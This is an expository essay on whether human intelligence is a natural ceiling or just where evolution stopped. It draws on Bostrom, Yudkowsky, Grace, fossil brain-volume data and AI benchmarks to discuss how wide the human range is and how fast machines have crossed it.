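# Human intelligence as an evolutionary stopping point rather than a natural ceiling

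## The claim and the background it needs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might one day surpass human ability, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization. Bostrom (2014) repeated the claim in *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, calling us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and saying that we hold that position because we got there first. Intelligence in this debate means the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task, which is broader than a score on an IQ test. It is also different from brain size, although fossils preserve little else that bears on it.

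Bostrom's claim rests on a civilization threshold, the lowest average intelligence at which a species could start and sustain a technological civilization. If our ancestors' intelligence rose slowly over millions of years, and civilization followed soon after they crossed the threshold, then the people who built the first cities were barely above it, and so are we. Human intelligence would then be at a stopping point, the level where evolution happened to leave it. A ceiling, by contrast, is a level that no mind, or no mind of some stated kind, can exceed. In another quote from his book, collected on organism.earth, Bostrom denies that there is any reason to think *Homo sapiens* has reached the peak of what a biological system can do. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* goes further, calling human ability a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker" that slow neurons and the width of the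 birth canal happened to fix.

Some scientists take the opposite view. Mind Matters (2022) quotes the neuroscientist Michel Hofman, who says that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", and Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who put the human brain within 10–20% of its absolute maximum. Even if both estimates are correct, they set a ceiling only for brains made of living neurons.

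### How selection sets a trait

Natural selection responds only to fitness, which is expected reproductive success. A heritable trait rises while a small increase adds more to fitness in some ways than it reduces it in others. The trait stops rising when the gain and loss are equal, and that point need not be its physical maximum.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the rule to the body's energy budget. In a species near equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about the same fitness whether the body spends it on the brain or on the immune system. If the immune system offered the better return, individuals who diverted energy there would leave more offspring, and brains would shrink until the two returns matched. So the brain stops growing when the energy for further growth would add more fitness elsewhere in the body, and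 that point may be far below any limit that physics imposes.

Selection is also slow. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% therefore has about a 6% chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it would take about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, longer than the history of farming. Traits that depend on thousands of genetic variants can change faster, because selection can shift all the frequencies a little at once. Still, a trait may be well short of its balance point because conditions changed before selection caught up.

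### Two kinds of return

Adding to a brain affects fitness in two steps. The cognitive return is the ability gained from a given addition to the brain, such as more neurons or a better design. The fitness return is the reproductive success gained from a given addition to ability. Write *E* for the energy a body spends on its brain, *A* for ability, *W* for the fitness that ability brings, and *C* for the fitness lost by taking energy from other organs. Selection enlarges the brain as long as

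(d*W*/d*A*) × (d*A*/d*E*) > d*C*/d*E*

The left side is the fitness return times the cognitive return, so growth stops when either falls close to zero, however large the other is.

Suppose a hunter lives on deer and already outwits nearly all of them, an example that extends one of Yudkowsky's. More neurons would improve the hunter's planning and arithmetic but bring home no more meat, so they offer a good cognitive return but no fitness return. Now suppose the deer are wary and a cleverer hunter would eat far better. The fitness return on intelligence is high, but extra neurons add no intelligence because short-term memory is the bottleneck. The brain stays the same size in both cases, so measuring the skull could not distinguish them. Only the memory bottleneck limits thinking, and it limits only one brain design, since a mutation that relieved it would restart brain growth.

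A plateau is a region in which devoting many more resources to a mind adds little ability or little reproductive success. Much of the disagreement about human intelligence is about which of these has levelled off. Yudkowsky illustrates the loose link between ability and offspring with the mathematician John von Neumann, who was reputedly among the cleverest people who ever lived and had one child.

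### Brain sizes and dates

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and other writers say three. Measurements fall in between. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the average space inside the skull, a close stand-in for brain volume, as 405 ml in chimpanzees and 1,330 ml in living humans, a ratio of 3.3. Its figure for *Homo sapiens* of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 12,000 years ago, is 1,499 ml, or 3.7 times the chimpanzee average. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (Pittella, 2024) gives weights of 1,400 g for the human brain and 390 g for the chimpanzee brain, a ratio of 3.6. In *Cerebral torque is human specific and unrelated to brain size*, Xiang, Crow and Roberts (2019) scanned 91 people and 78 chimpanzees and found the human brain 1.57 times as long and as high and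 1.54 times as wide, which implies about 3.8 times the volume if the shapes match.

The gap in neuron count may be smaller. Pittella's review reports 7.4 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex of the only chimpanzee counted, and human averages of 10.2 to 21 billion depending on the study and counting method, which is about 1.4 to 2.8 times as many.

Early hominins, members of the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived between about 3.9 and 3.0 million years ago, had an average brain volume of 446 ml. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a range of 307 to 461 ml for chimpanzees. *Homo erectus* later averaged 959 ml, and Neanderthals averaged 1,415 ml, which is more than the average for people today.

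*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and found that brain volume grew in two bursts. It stayed level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level again until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. If that is right, an observer a million years ago would have seen no growth over the previous half a million years and could easily have mistaken that for a limit.

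Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, dispute the stop-and-start picture. After accounting for body size and how the species are related, they found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones. Both analyses find that brains were still growing late in the record, which is the point that matters most for the argument about ceilings. Average brain size has since fallen, by about 11% according to the means given by Tattersall and colleagues, who take the fall as evidence that modern human thought came from a new way of using the brain, not simply from continued growth in volume.

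Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that extra brain must have added useful ability, and that this ability must have led to more offspring. As brains became more efficient, selection could have kept ability constant and shrunk the organ to save energy, but brains grew instead. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, because a richer diet would also have enlarged brains by making their energy needs easier to meet. It also applies only to the past. Yudkowsky grants that selection for larger brains has not been strong in very recent evolution, citing in part the possibility that Neanderthals had larger brains than ours.

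### Four reasons a trait might stop

Anyone who thinks that greater intelligence would have been an improvement has to explain why evolution did not already produce it. Bostrom and Sandberg raise this problem for human enhancement in general in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *evolution heuristic* lists their three possible answers: conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, selection favours reproduction over what people value, and engineers can make changes that natural selection could not. It helps to separate four explanations for the level of human intelligence by what we would expect to find if each were true.

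| Explanation | What it predicts | What follows about a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization interrupted the climb | Abler people left more offspring until recently, and ability was still rising when civilization began | None. With more time, humans would have become more intelligent |
| A bodily constraint blocked the climb | Brains press against an identifiable limit, such as the pelvis or the food supply, with heavy losses just beyond it; lifting the limit lets the trait rise | At most a ceiling for bodies built like ours |
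| Costs and benefits balanced | People well above and well below the average both leave fewer offspring; variants that raise ability do harm elsewhere; the average moves when conditions change | None for ability, though the fitness return has levelled off |
| Further ability is unattainable | Larger brains, better designs and machines all stall near the same level, and the ablest people bunch together just beneath it | A true ceiling |

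These can overlap. A bodily constraint is an extreme balance in which the disadvantages of any further increase rise very steeply, and a species could be close to a balance when civilization changed the advantages and disadvantages. Writers cause confusion when they report evidence for a balance as evidence for a ceiling. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, in Philosophy Now, argues that intelligence tops out at the human type because selection does not favor any more of it. The deer hunter example shows why this does not follow. Ability can increase without bringing extra offspring, and an engineer could build for that ability directly.

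Fossils provide some evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a steady rise in intelligence was interrupted. Gingerich infers that brain size typically changed by about 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of spread) from one generation to the next, while the net change over 3.2 million years averages about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. If brain size could change that readily, steady selection for larger brains should have increased it much more, and much sooner. Selection for larger brains was probably intermittent or opposed by something else, and either would look more like a shifting balance than a long rise cut short. This argument applies only to brain volume, though. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, because size alone is easy for selection to change. Improvements in how the brain works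 may have had to wait for rare mutations.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Natural selection tracks fitness. The level at which it leaves a trait depends on what paid in offspring and is no measure of what is possible.
2. The costs that held human intelligence back, such as difficult births and the brain's appetite for energy, are peculiar to bodies.
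3. Civilization began soon after hominins crossed the civilization threshold, before selection could carry them far beyond it.
4. Therefore the human level marks no ceiling on intelligence.

It is uncontroversial in biology that selection tracks fitness rather than intelligence itself, so the fact that evolution stopped at human intelligence does not show that this is the limit. The claim about intelligence's demands on the body extends the point to machines. The web page *Human-level is not the limit* argues that humans are just the first generally intelligent system that worked, and that evolution was subject to constraints that AI developers are not. This step would fail if the real obstacle were computational, for instance if coordinating more processing units brought diminishing returns whatever they were made of.

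A LessWrong commenter replying to a post by DragonGod states the claim about timing bluntly. Human mental abilities have barely changed in 20,000 years, the commenter writes, so we built civilization almost as soon as the ablest of us could, while hominins only slightly less able went millions of years without one. The dates are open to dispute, but they support Bostrom's "stupidest possible species" far more than they support the conclusion about ceilings. If people had been clever enough to build civilization for 200,000 years and had lacked only a large enough population or a steady climate, humans might be well above the threshold, and there would still be no sign of a ceiling.

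Bodily limits and the timing of civilization are also, to some extent, rival explanations for why intelligence stopped rising. If childbirth or hunger had already halted the rise, civilization did not interrupt it, and if intelligence was still rising fast when civilization arrived, bodily limits were holding it back only weakly. A defender can answer that these limits slowed the rise and civilization arrived before it could go further, but then each explains only part of why intelligence stopped where it did.

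This modest conclusion removes one reason for believing in a ceiling at the human level, and a machine slightly better than the best human thinker would satisfy it. *The Problem*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, starts from the absence of a ceiling at human-level capabilities, but a danger of that size requires minds far above ours. The claim that such minds can be built needs a further premise, that in some design people could actually build, more investment keeps producing substantially more ability.

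Yudkowsky gives three arguments that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling. First, there is no known reason why building intelligence should become sharply harder just past the human level, and it would be an odd coincidence if it did. Second, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that the brain's design has much room for improvement. Third, the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. The multiplication example is the weakest, since a pocket calculator beats us at it without being intelligent, and the hominin record covers only intelligence up to our level. One commenter in the LessWrong thread accepts that we may be the dumbest universal learners, but argues that a mind able to learn anything has no further leap of that kind to make. Even a mind far more intelligent than ours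 might gain little from it if progress on important problems depends more on slow experiments than on better thinking.

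## How wide the human range is: the scale from village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the gap between a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein is a small part of the range of possible intelligence. It can look like most of that range because people mostly compare themselves with other people. The essay illustrates the two views with two lines. The first has the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. The second is much longer, and a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near its left end, with the two humans side by side. Farther right is a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

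The long line combines two claims, that people differ very little from each other on any scale that also has room for mice and machines, and that the scale continues a long way past Einstein. Only the second bears directly on ceilings, and it does not follow from the first, since people could all be clustered just below a ceiling. But the first can be checked, because if people do differ little, an improving machine should get from the level of the least able person to that of the most able in very little time. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) turns the drawings into rival forecasts of how long this will take. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog, thinks the gap between mice and chimpanzees is far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein on any objective measure. He lists evolutionary work, neurons, brain structure and performance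 on various tasks, and people dispute only the last of these.

Yudkowsky credits Carl Shulman, another writer on AI, with noticing that some academics seem to picture a different scale. It places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a transhuman (a person enhanced by technology) and Einstein at equal intervals, in that order, so even the transhuman ranks below Einstein. Yudkowsky doesn't name these academics, and the scale may be partly a joke at their expense. But the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did object to the long line in person, telling Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference on the future of AI, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right."

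The essay does not give Hofstadter's reasons. Yudkowsky attributes the remark to a cultural gap, since he had encountered the idea of a Jupiter Brain at age twelve, and admits that this is generalizing from fiction. He places Einstein and the village idiot side by side because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. When the essay appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter replied that a mouse has all of those too. Comparing brain parts would therefore place Einstein next to the mouse as well, so the case for the long line needs other evidence.

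### Design, performance and effort

Anna Salamon, another commenter on Overcoming Bias, traced much of the confusion to mixing up how much design work it takes to build a mind with what the mind can accomplish. Minds may be spaced very differently on these two scales. Salamon thought the distance from chimpanzees to humans is obviously far greater than any distance between humans in terms of design work, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is much less obvious in terms of accomplishment. Design work can itself mean either how different two brains are or how much effort an engineer would need to get from the ability of one to the ability of the other, and these two measures can differ.

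Chess shows how far apart these can be, because chess players have numerical ratings. Under the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent can expect to take this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Every 400 points of difference therefore multiplies the odds by ten. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives typical ratings of around 1,000 for a beginner and 1,800 for a strong club player. Garry Kasparov was rated 2,795 in 1997, when he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. If the formula holds over so wide a gap, the odds against the beginner are about 31,000 to 1 in Kasparov's favour. Yet their brains have the same parts in the same places, and a neurologist would probably struggle to tell from scans which one was the champion's.

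Even for the same chess results, the shape of the scale depends on the unit. On a one-metre ruler with the beginner at the left end and Kasparov at the right, the club player stands at 45 cm if the ruler measures rating points, which is close to the evenly spaced scale. If it measures the odds of beating the beginner, the club player, at 100 to 1, stands about 3 mm from the left end, and Kasparov is alone on the far right, where Hofstadter wanted Einstein. A commenter on Overcoming Bias made the same complaint about intelligence, saying that Einstein might be 20% smarter than the commenter, or three times, or ten times, and that each answer is correct on some scale.

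In his reply to Salamon, Yudkowsky granted that his drawing is less obvious as a picture of accomplishment, but doubted that a scale of accomplishment would differ from his as much as people thought. Anyone can produce a huge gap by picking a slanted measure, such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. Accomplishment also depends on luck. Suppose Einstein had a clone who received the same education up to the age of 23 and was then locked in an asylum. The clone would have the same mind but would have accomplished almost nothing. Yudkowsky also imagined a virus that kills enough clever people to lower the distribution of IQ by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, he said, and some of them would be people who in our world manage a McDonald's.

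The clone example is a good reason not to measure intelligence by fame. It applies less to chess, where players compete directly. Much of Kasparov's advantage came from decades of study, but engineers trying to beat him must close the whole gap, whether it came from genes or practice. The virus story is a weaker argument because it leaves open whether the new physicists would be any good. They would fill the university posts, but Hofstadter's side could deny that they would have discovered general relativity.

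A more useful suggestion from the thread is to split abilities by type. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons and could recognize objects and guess what other people wanted. In slow, deliberate reasoning, they may be further apart than the village idiot and a chimpanzee. The commenter guessed that a good reasoner does more of this reasoning in 30 minutes than an average person does in a lifetime, which sounds far too high. But if this split is right, the human range should be narrow on tasks we evolved to do, like seeing, and wide on tasks people invented, like chess and physics.

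### The broken rocket car

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace argues that even if the least and most able people have almost identical brains, a machine would not necessarily cross the human range very quickly. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop.

Grace compares human brains to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Next to them is a car you are building yourself, which is still slower than all of them. Even if your car reaches two miles an hour, it may be far from matching the fast ones. A slow rocket car already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and may just have a broken fuel tank that could be fixed in an afternoon. Your own car might need two centuries of engineering to go as fast. Similarly, a severely impaired human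 brain has nearly all of an able brain's design, while a machine that performs equally badly may have none of it.

The same reasoning implies that AI was about to overtake living humans once it passed dead ones, because the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of dead humans long ago, and this was no sign that it would soon overtake the living. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed and replied that this was the point, because similar structure does not guarantee that two brains are close in the ways that count. The example also makes the bottom of the human range hard to define. A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that enough mutations can leave a person in a permanent coma, so if "village idiot" means the least able human alive, the range extends down to no ability at all.

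Grace also gives an evolutionary reason to expect a spread of ability however hard brains are to improve. Harmful mutations keep arising, and selection keeps removing them. In the simplest textbook model, each child receives on average *U* new harmful mutations that affect the brain, and each mutation lowers fitness by a fraction *s*. The number a person carries then settles at an average of *U*/*s*, with a standard deviation of √(*U*/*s*). For illustration, if *U* were 0.5 and *s* were 0.005, the average person would carry 100 such mutations, and about 2% of people would carry fewer than 80. Neither *U* nor *s* depends on how hard it would be to design a better brain, so if harmful mutations cause much of the variation, an engineer can learn very little about that difficulty from the width of the human range. The one exception Grace allows is that the harm done by a single mutation might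 track the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

One reader asked whether computers might also go quickly from poor to good examples of one design. Grace thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best anyone has managed to design, and it would be strange to have a good design and only broken copies of it. This reply has held up less well than the rest, because developers of neural networks can have a good design but only weak versions of it until they train a larger one on more data. Doing so takes money and effort, so crossing the human range need not be instant, but it may not take a new invention at every step either.

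None of this supports a ceiling at the human level, and Grace says in the comments that AI far beyond human abilities is likely. If the mutation argument is right, the ablest people would be those with the fewest harmful mutations, and someone with none could be abler than anyone who has ever lived, with no change to the basic design.

### How long machines took in games and image recognition

In a follow-up three days later, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) set aside the argument from brains and asked for more direct evidence of how long a machine takes to go from performing like an ordinary person to performing like Einstein. In 2020, AI Impacts examined several tasks for which it could find dates, though the dates depend heavily on who counts as a beginner and who counts as a champion.

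Draughts came first, and according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), its first program ran in 1951. By 1956 Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that could apparently beat novices, though the evidence for that date is thin, mostly a television demonstration. The date when programs reached the top of the human range is also a judgement call. The program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley in 1994 without winning a game, because Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws.

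AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes a rating of 800 as beginner level. It dates the first machine at that level to 1957, relying on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no sources. It dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Kasparov's 2,851. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the endpoint because winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

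*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years, which suggest that programs were already better than human beginners by 1987. In May 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that beat him. Grace therefore treats 2017 as the year programs finished crossing the human range. The crossing was quicker in the computer game StarCraft, taking about 21 years from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

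AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and in the usual test a person or program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts tested five untrained people for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median error rate was 19%. For the top of the range, it used the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. The program AlexNet reached 15.3% in 2012, and another program reached 4.5% in 2015.

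| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to top human level | Years of further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 4 | about 38 | 13, ending in perfect play |
| Chess | about 0 | about 49 | 14 |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 | 3 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 21 | about 2 |
| Image recognition | over 14 | 3 | 5 |

In the four games, programs reached the level of a human beginner fairly soon and then took decades to reach the top. If the long line were a timetable, programs would have taken a long time to reach beginner level and then quickly passed the best humans, which is roughly what happened with labelling images. This contrast fits the idea that people differ little in abilities that evolution gave them and a lot in games they invented. But images are the only example of a narrow human range, and the "champion" there was an annotator who had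 practised on a few hundred pictures. A gifted and obsessive labeller might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer.

The time AI takes to cross the human range is also a poor measure of the range's width, because it depends on how fast the field is moving. AlexNet arrived just as neural networks were taking over image recognition, so the three-year crossing may reflect fast progress as much as a narrow range. Comparing progress below and above the level of the human champion partly avoids this problem. In chess, the best machine gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020. Ratings from different pools of players are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that progress slowed at the level of the best human.

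So a slow crossing of the human range is evidence against the forecast that machines will leap from village idiot to Einstein, and against the drawing as a picture of engineering effort, but it is not evidence for a ceiling. The best human chess players have similar ratings. Magnus Carlsen's record of 2,882, set in 2014, is only 31 points above Kasparov's 2,851. Machines had already passed that level by then, though the small gap might have suggested a limit just above the best humans.

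### Language models since 2022

Language models are a better test than chess programs because a single system attempts many kinds of task. In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people and models on one scale. It used a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model, and added groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from earlier studies. An average human scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a specialist in the relevant field 2.54 and a top performer 4.53. The lab estimates that the best models passed the average human in late 2022, the skilled generalist in early 2024 and the specialist in 2025. It projects that they will reach the top performer in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

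That is about five years for the upper half of the human range. Five years is slow for anyone who expected the crossing to take weeks, but fast compared with the seven decades between the first draughts program, in 1951, and late 2022. The projection assumes that progress continues in a straight line, and it is already dated because the strongest model in the data was OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025.

The three lower human groups on the lab's scale are almost exactly one unit apart, like the figures on the evenly spaced scale that Yudkowsky mocked. The top performer is two units above the specialist, which is closer to Hofstadter's view. However, the unit is based on how hard the tests are for AI, so the scale measures how much progress AI developers had to make and doesn't measure how much the brains of generalists and champions differ.

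In some of the tests, the human gap has little to do with general ability either. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions. In the scores the lab collected, people who had or were working toward a doctorate in the relevant field got 81% in one study and 70% in another. People at the same level in other fields, who had plenty of incentive to do well, got 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The gap is wider because the test favors questions that outsiders tended to miss, but most of it is surely due to knowledge. A model trained on nearly everything written can close a gap like that without being any better at thinking.

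Training data may explain why language models slowed down, if they did, somewhere inside the human range. The models learn first from text that people wrote, and far more of it is ordinary than brilliant. Imitating that text could bring a model quickly to an average level and then help less and less. If so, the time language models take to go from average to outstanding depends on how developers train them, and a machine that learned another way could take more or less time.

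*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, AI systems passed documented expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured medical diagnosis. In July 2026, people were still clearly better at working reliably over long tasks, knowing what they do not know and learning from few examples. The paper also reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months, or grown tenfold in roughly two years.

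*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines a model's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This measures the difficulty of the task but doesn't place the model on the scale from village idiot to Einstein. A model that can do a two-hour expert task half the time could be better than most people, who might never finish it, and worse than every expert. So a doubling of the time horizon every seven months shows fast progress but doesn't show how wide the human range is.

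The lab had to leave out 8 of its 38 tests to get a sensible ordering of people. Most of its human groups have only two to four scores each, from studies with different time limits and incentives. One reader of its post objected that average humans and specialists still have jobs. The lab answered that matching specialists on closed questions does not mean a model can replace them, because real work involves ambiguity and long revision that the tests leave out.

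### If intelligence is not one quantity

The eight tests the lab removed are the ones that are easy for people but have been hard for machines, such as visual puzzles and common-sense questions. With them included, the average human ranked above both the specialists and the skilled generalists. This is partly because nobody had given the average humans the hardest science tests. But the lab also saw a real difference between people and machines. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where things are in a room, but an AI model that can solve the same problem often can't.

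Some critics deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (*The Technium*, 2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly expects machines to surpass us in many dimensions, but no single machine to surpass us in all of them, just as no machine today outdoes an average person at every physical task.

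In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them against each other. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with errors hardly anyone would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, one such error does not show that a system is stupid, nor does a high IQ score show that it is generally clever. IQ tests may track a wider set of abilities in humans, but that does not mean they do so in AI.

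Two tasks are enough to show the problem of weights. Suppose a person scores 2 out of 10 for arithmetic and 9 for conversation, and a program scores 10 and 3. If both tasks count equally, the program averages 6.5 and the person 5.5. If conversation counts three times as much, the person averages 7.25 and the program 4.75. The choice of weights stops mattering only when one mind is at least as good as the other at every task, which is rare between species, as the squirrel shows. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single line is a fair rough summary of the range from village idiot to Einstein. It is much less reliable when extended to mice at one end and machines at the other.

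Kelly also suggests that humans could be at the maximum, since every physical quantity is finite, intelligence must therefore have a limit, and nobody has shown that the limit is above us. But the existence of a limit is no reason to expect that humans are at it, and Kelly cannot consistently put humans at the top while denying that minds can be ranked on a single scale. His better formulation is that each dimension of thinking has its own limit. His own examples show that humans have not reached the limit in several dimensions, since squirrels are better than us at remembering places and calculators are better at arithmetic.

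The claim that the best human performance on a given task is usually well below the best possible mostly holds when checked task by task. Chess and Go support it, but draughts is a partial exception. Researchers solved the game in 2007, finding how each side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. Tinsley had already held a strong program to six draws in a row, so the best human was probably close to the limit, though a program could still get better at punishing weaker opponents. That limit comes from the rules of draughts, not from Tinsley's brain. On ImageNet, a trained annotator with a 5.1% error rate also had little room to improve, because the rate can't fall below zero.

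The picture of the human range as one short segment holds up less well, since the range is wide in chess and seems narrow in recognizing pictures. Machines also won't cross it at a single moment. Grace (2015) observed in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that skills develop at different rates, so an AI that finally has every human skill will already be far past us in many of them. Machines passed us in arithmetic decades ago. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the last human advantages will ever disappear while machines and people have such different designs, but machines would not need to eliminate those advantages to beat humans at most of what matters.

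Bostrom's "stupidest possible species" claim has the same difficulty, since it ranks species on a single scale and places the threshold for civilization at a point on it. If there is no single scale, the threshold becomes a set of abilities, perhaps including language, teaching and planning over years. A species could have far more of one ability than it needs and barely enough of another.

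## Whether civilization began as soon as humans were clever enough

Bostrom's timing argument for calling humans the "stupidest possible species" depends on intelligence having risen slowly and on civilization starting soon after a species is intelligent enough to create it. The species would then have little time to evolve further before civilization began.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a version of this argument, which Douglas Reay reports in *How minimal is our intelligence?* (Reay, 2012). If civilization had been possible at a lower average IQ, it would have begun at that level, and we would now have less intelligence for solving the problems it causes. Reay adds that we should expect those problems to be hard for us, because a species that found them easy would probably have built civilization sooner. The dates are better evidence than the difficulty of our problems, which is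 weak evidence because a much cleverer species would presumably build more complicated cities and banks and then struggle to run those.

### Rate times delay

Suppose average intelligence is rising by *r* standard deviations per thousand years when a species crosses the threshold, and civilization begins *d* thousand years later. If the rate stays constant, the average at the start of civilization exceeds the threshold by

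excess = *r* × *d*

The standard deviation here is the spread among people today, so 1 SD corresponds to 15 IQ points. The rates and delays in this table are hypothetical.

| Rate of rise | Excess after 10,000 years | Excess after 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD per thousand years | 0.1 SD | 1 SD |
| 0.1 SD per thousand years | 1 SD | 10 SD |

If intelligence evolved at the slow rate and civilization followed after the short delay, its founders were the equivalent of 1.5 IQ points (0.1 SD) above the minimum, which fits Bostrom's phrase very well. With the fast rate and the long delay, they were 10 SD above it, which is far too much to call them barely clever enough. The conclusion depends on both the rate and the delay, and nobody has measured either.

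Whether 1 SD counts as "barely" depends partly on how much a civilization relies on a few exceptional inventors. If ability follows a bell curve, raising the average by 1 SD makes people at least 3 SD above the old average about 17 times as common, up from 1 in 740 to 1 in 44. A civilization that relied on such people would gain a lot.

Fossils provide a rough check on the rate. The net rise in brain volume that Gingerich found is equivalent to about 0.004 SD per thousand years, assuming 25-year generations. If intelligence rose at the same pace, a delay of 100,000 years would add only 0.4 SD. But brain volume in that series rose in bursts, and intelligence may have risen faster than volume.

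The formula assumes a smooth, continuing rise, so it could overestimate or underestimate how far past the threshold a species gets. If intelligence stopped rising soon after a species crossed the threshold, even a very long delay would add almost nothing. If intelligence rose in jumps, a species could land well past the threshold as it crossed. For example, a single 2 SD jump would carry a species 1 SD past the threshold on average, even with no delay.

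### The long wait

Civilization came late in the history of our species. *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, a summary from CARTA, a research centre on human origins, says that *Homo sapiens* emerged about 200,000 years ago and spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. An article in The Conversation on why civilization took so long puts the age of the species at 250,000 to 350,000 years. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago. *Becoming Human*, by the archaeologist Colin Renfrew, says that the first urban centres appeared in Mesopotamia not long after 4000 BC, with writing soon afterwards.

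MIT Technology Review credits Renfrew with the name "sapient paradox" for the long wait between the emergence of modern humans and the first crops. The blog post *sapient paradox* (2009) divides human history into a "speciation" phase, in which modern humans emerged in Africa at least 70,000 to 100,000 years ago, and a "tectonic" phase, which began 10,000 years ago and runs from the first crops to the internet. The two phases are well over 50,000 years apart. CARTA finds few radical changes in behaviour during the gap. People at Blombos, in South Africa, cut a grid into a piece of ochre and made shell beads about 70,000 years ago, and others painted caves in France and Spain between 35,000 and 15,000 years ago.

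The timing argument depends on how long civilization took to begin after people became clever enough for it, and nobody knows when they reached that threshold. If the first *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 years ago, were already clever enough, the delay before farming was about 290,000 years. Even a gain of only 0.01 SD per thousand years would have put people 2.9 SD above the threshold by then. If they reached it at about the time of the Blombos beads, the delay was nearer 60,000 years and the same rate would have put them 0.6 SD above it. Counting from the first cities instead of the first farms would lengthen the delay by 5,600 years and add only 0.06 SD.

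The beads and the ochre are some evidence of minds like ours, but they don't show which estimate of the delay before civilization is right. People who could string beads may not have been able to plan an irrigation system, or they may have been able to but never needed one.

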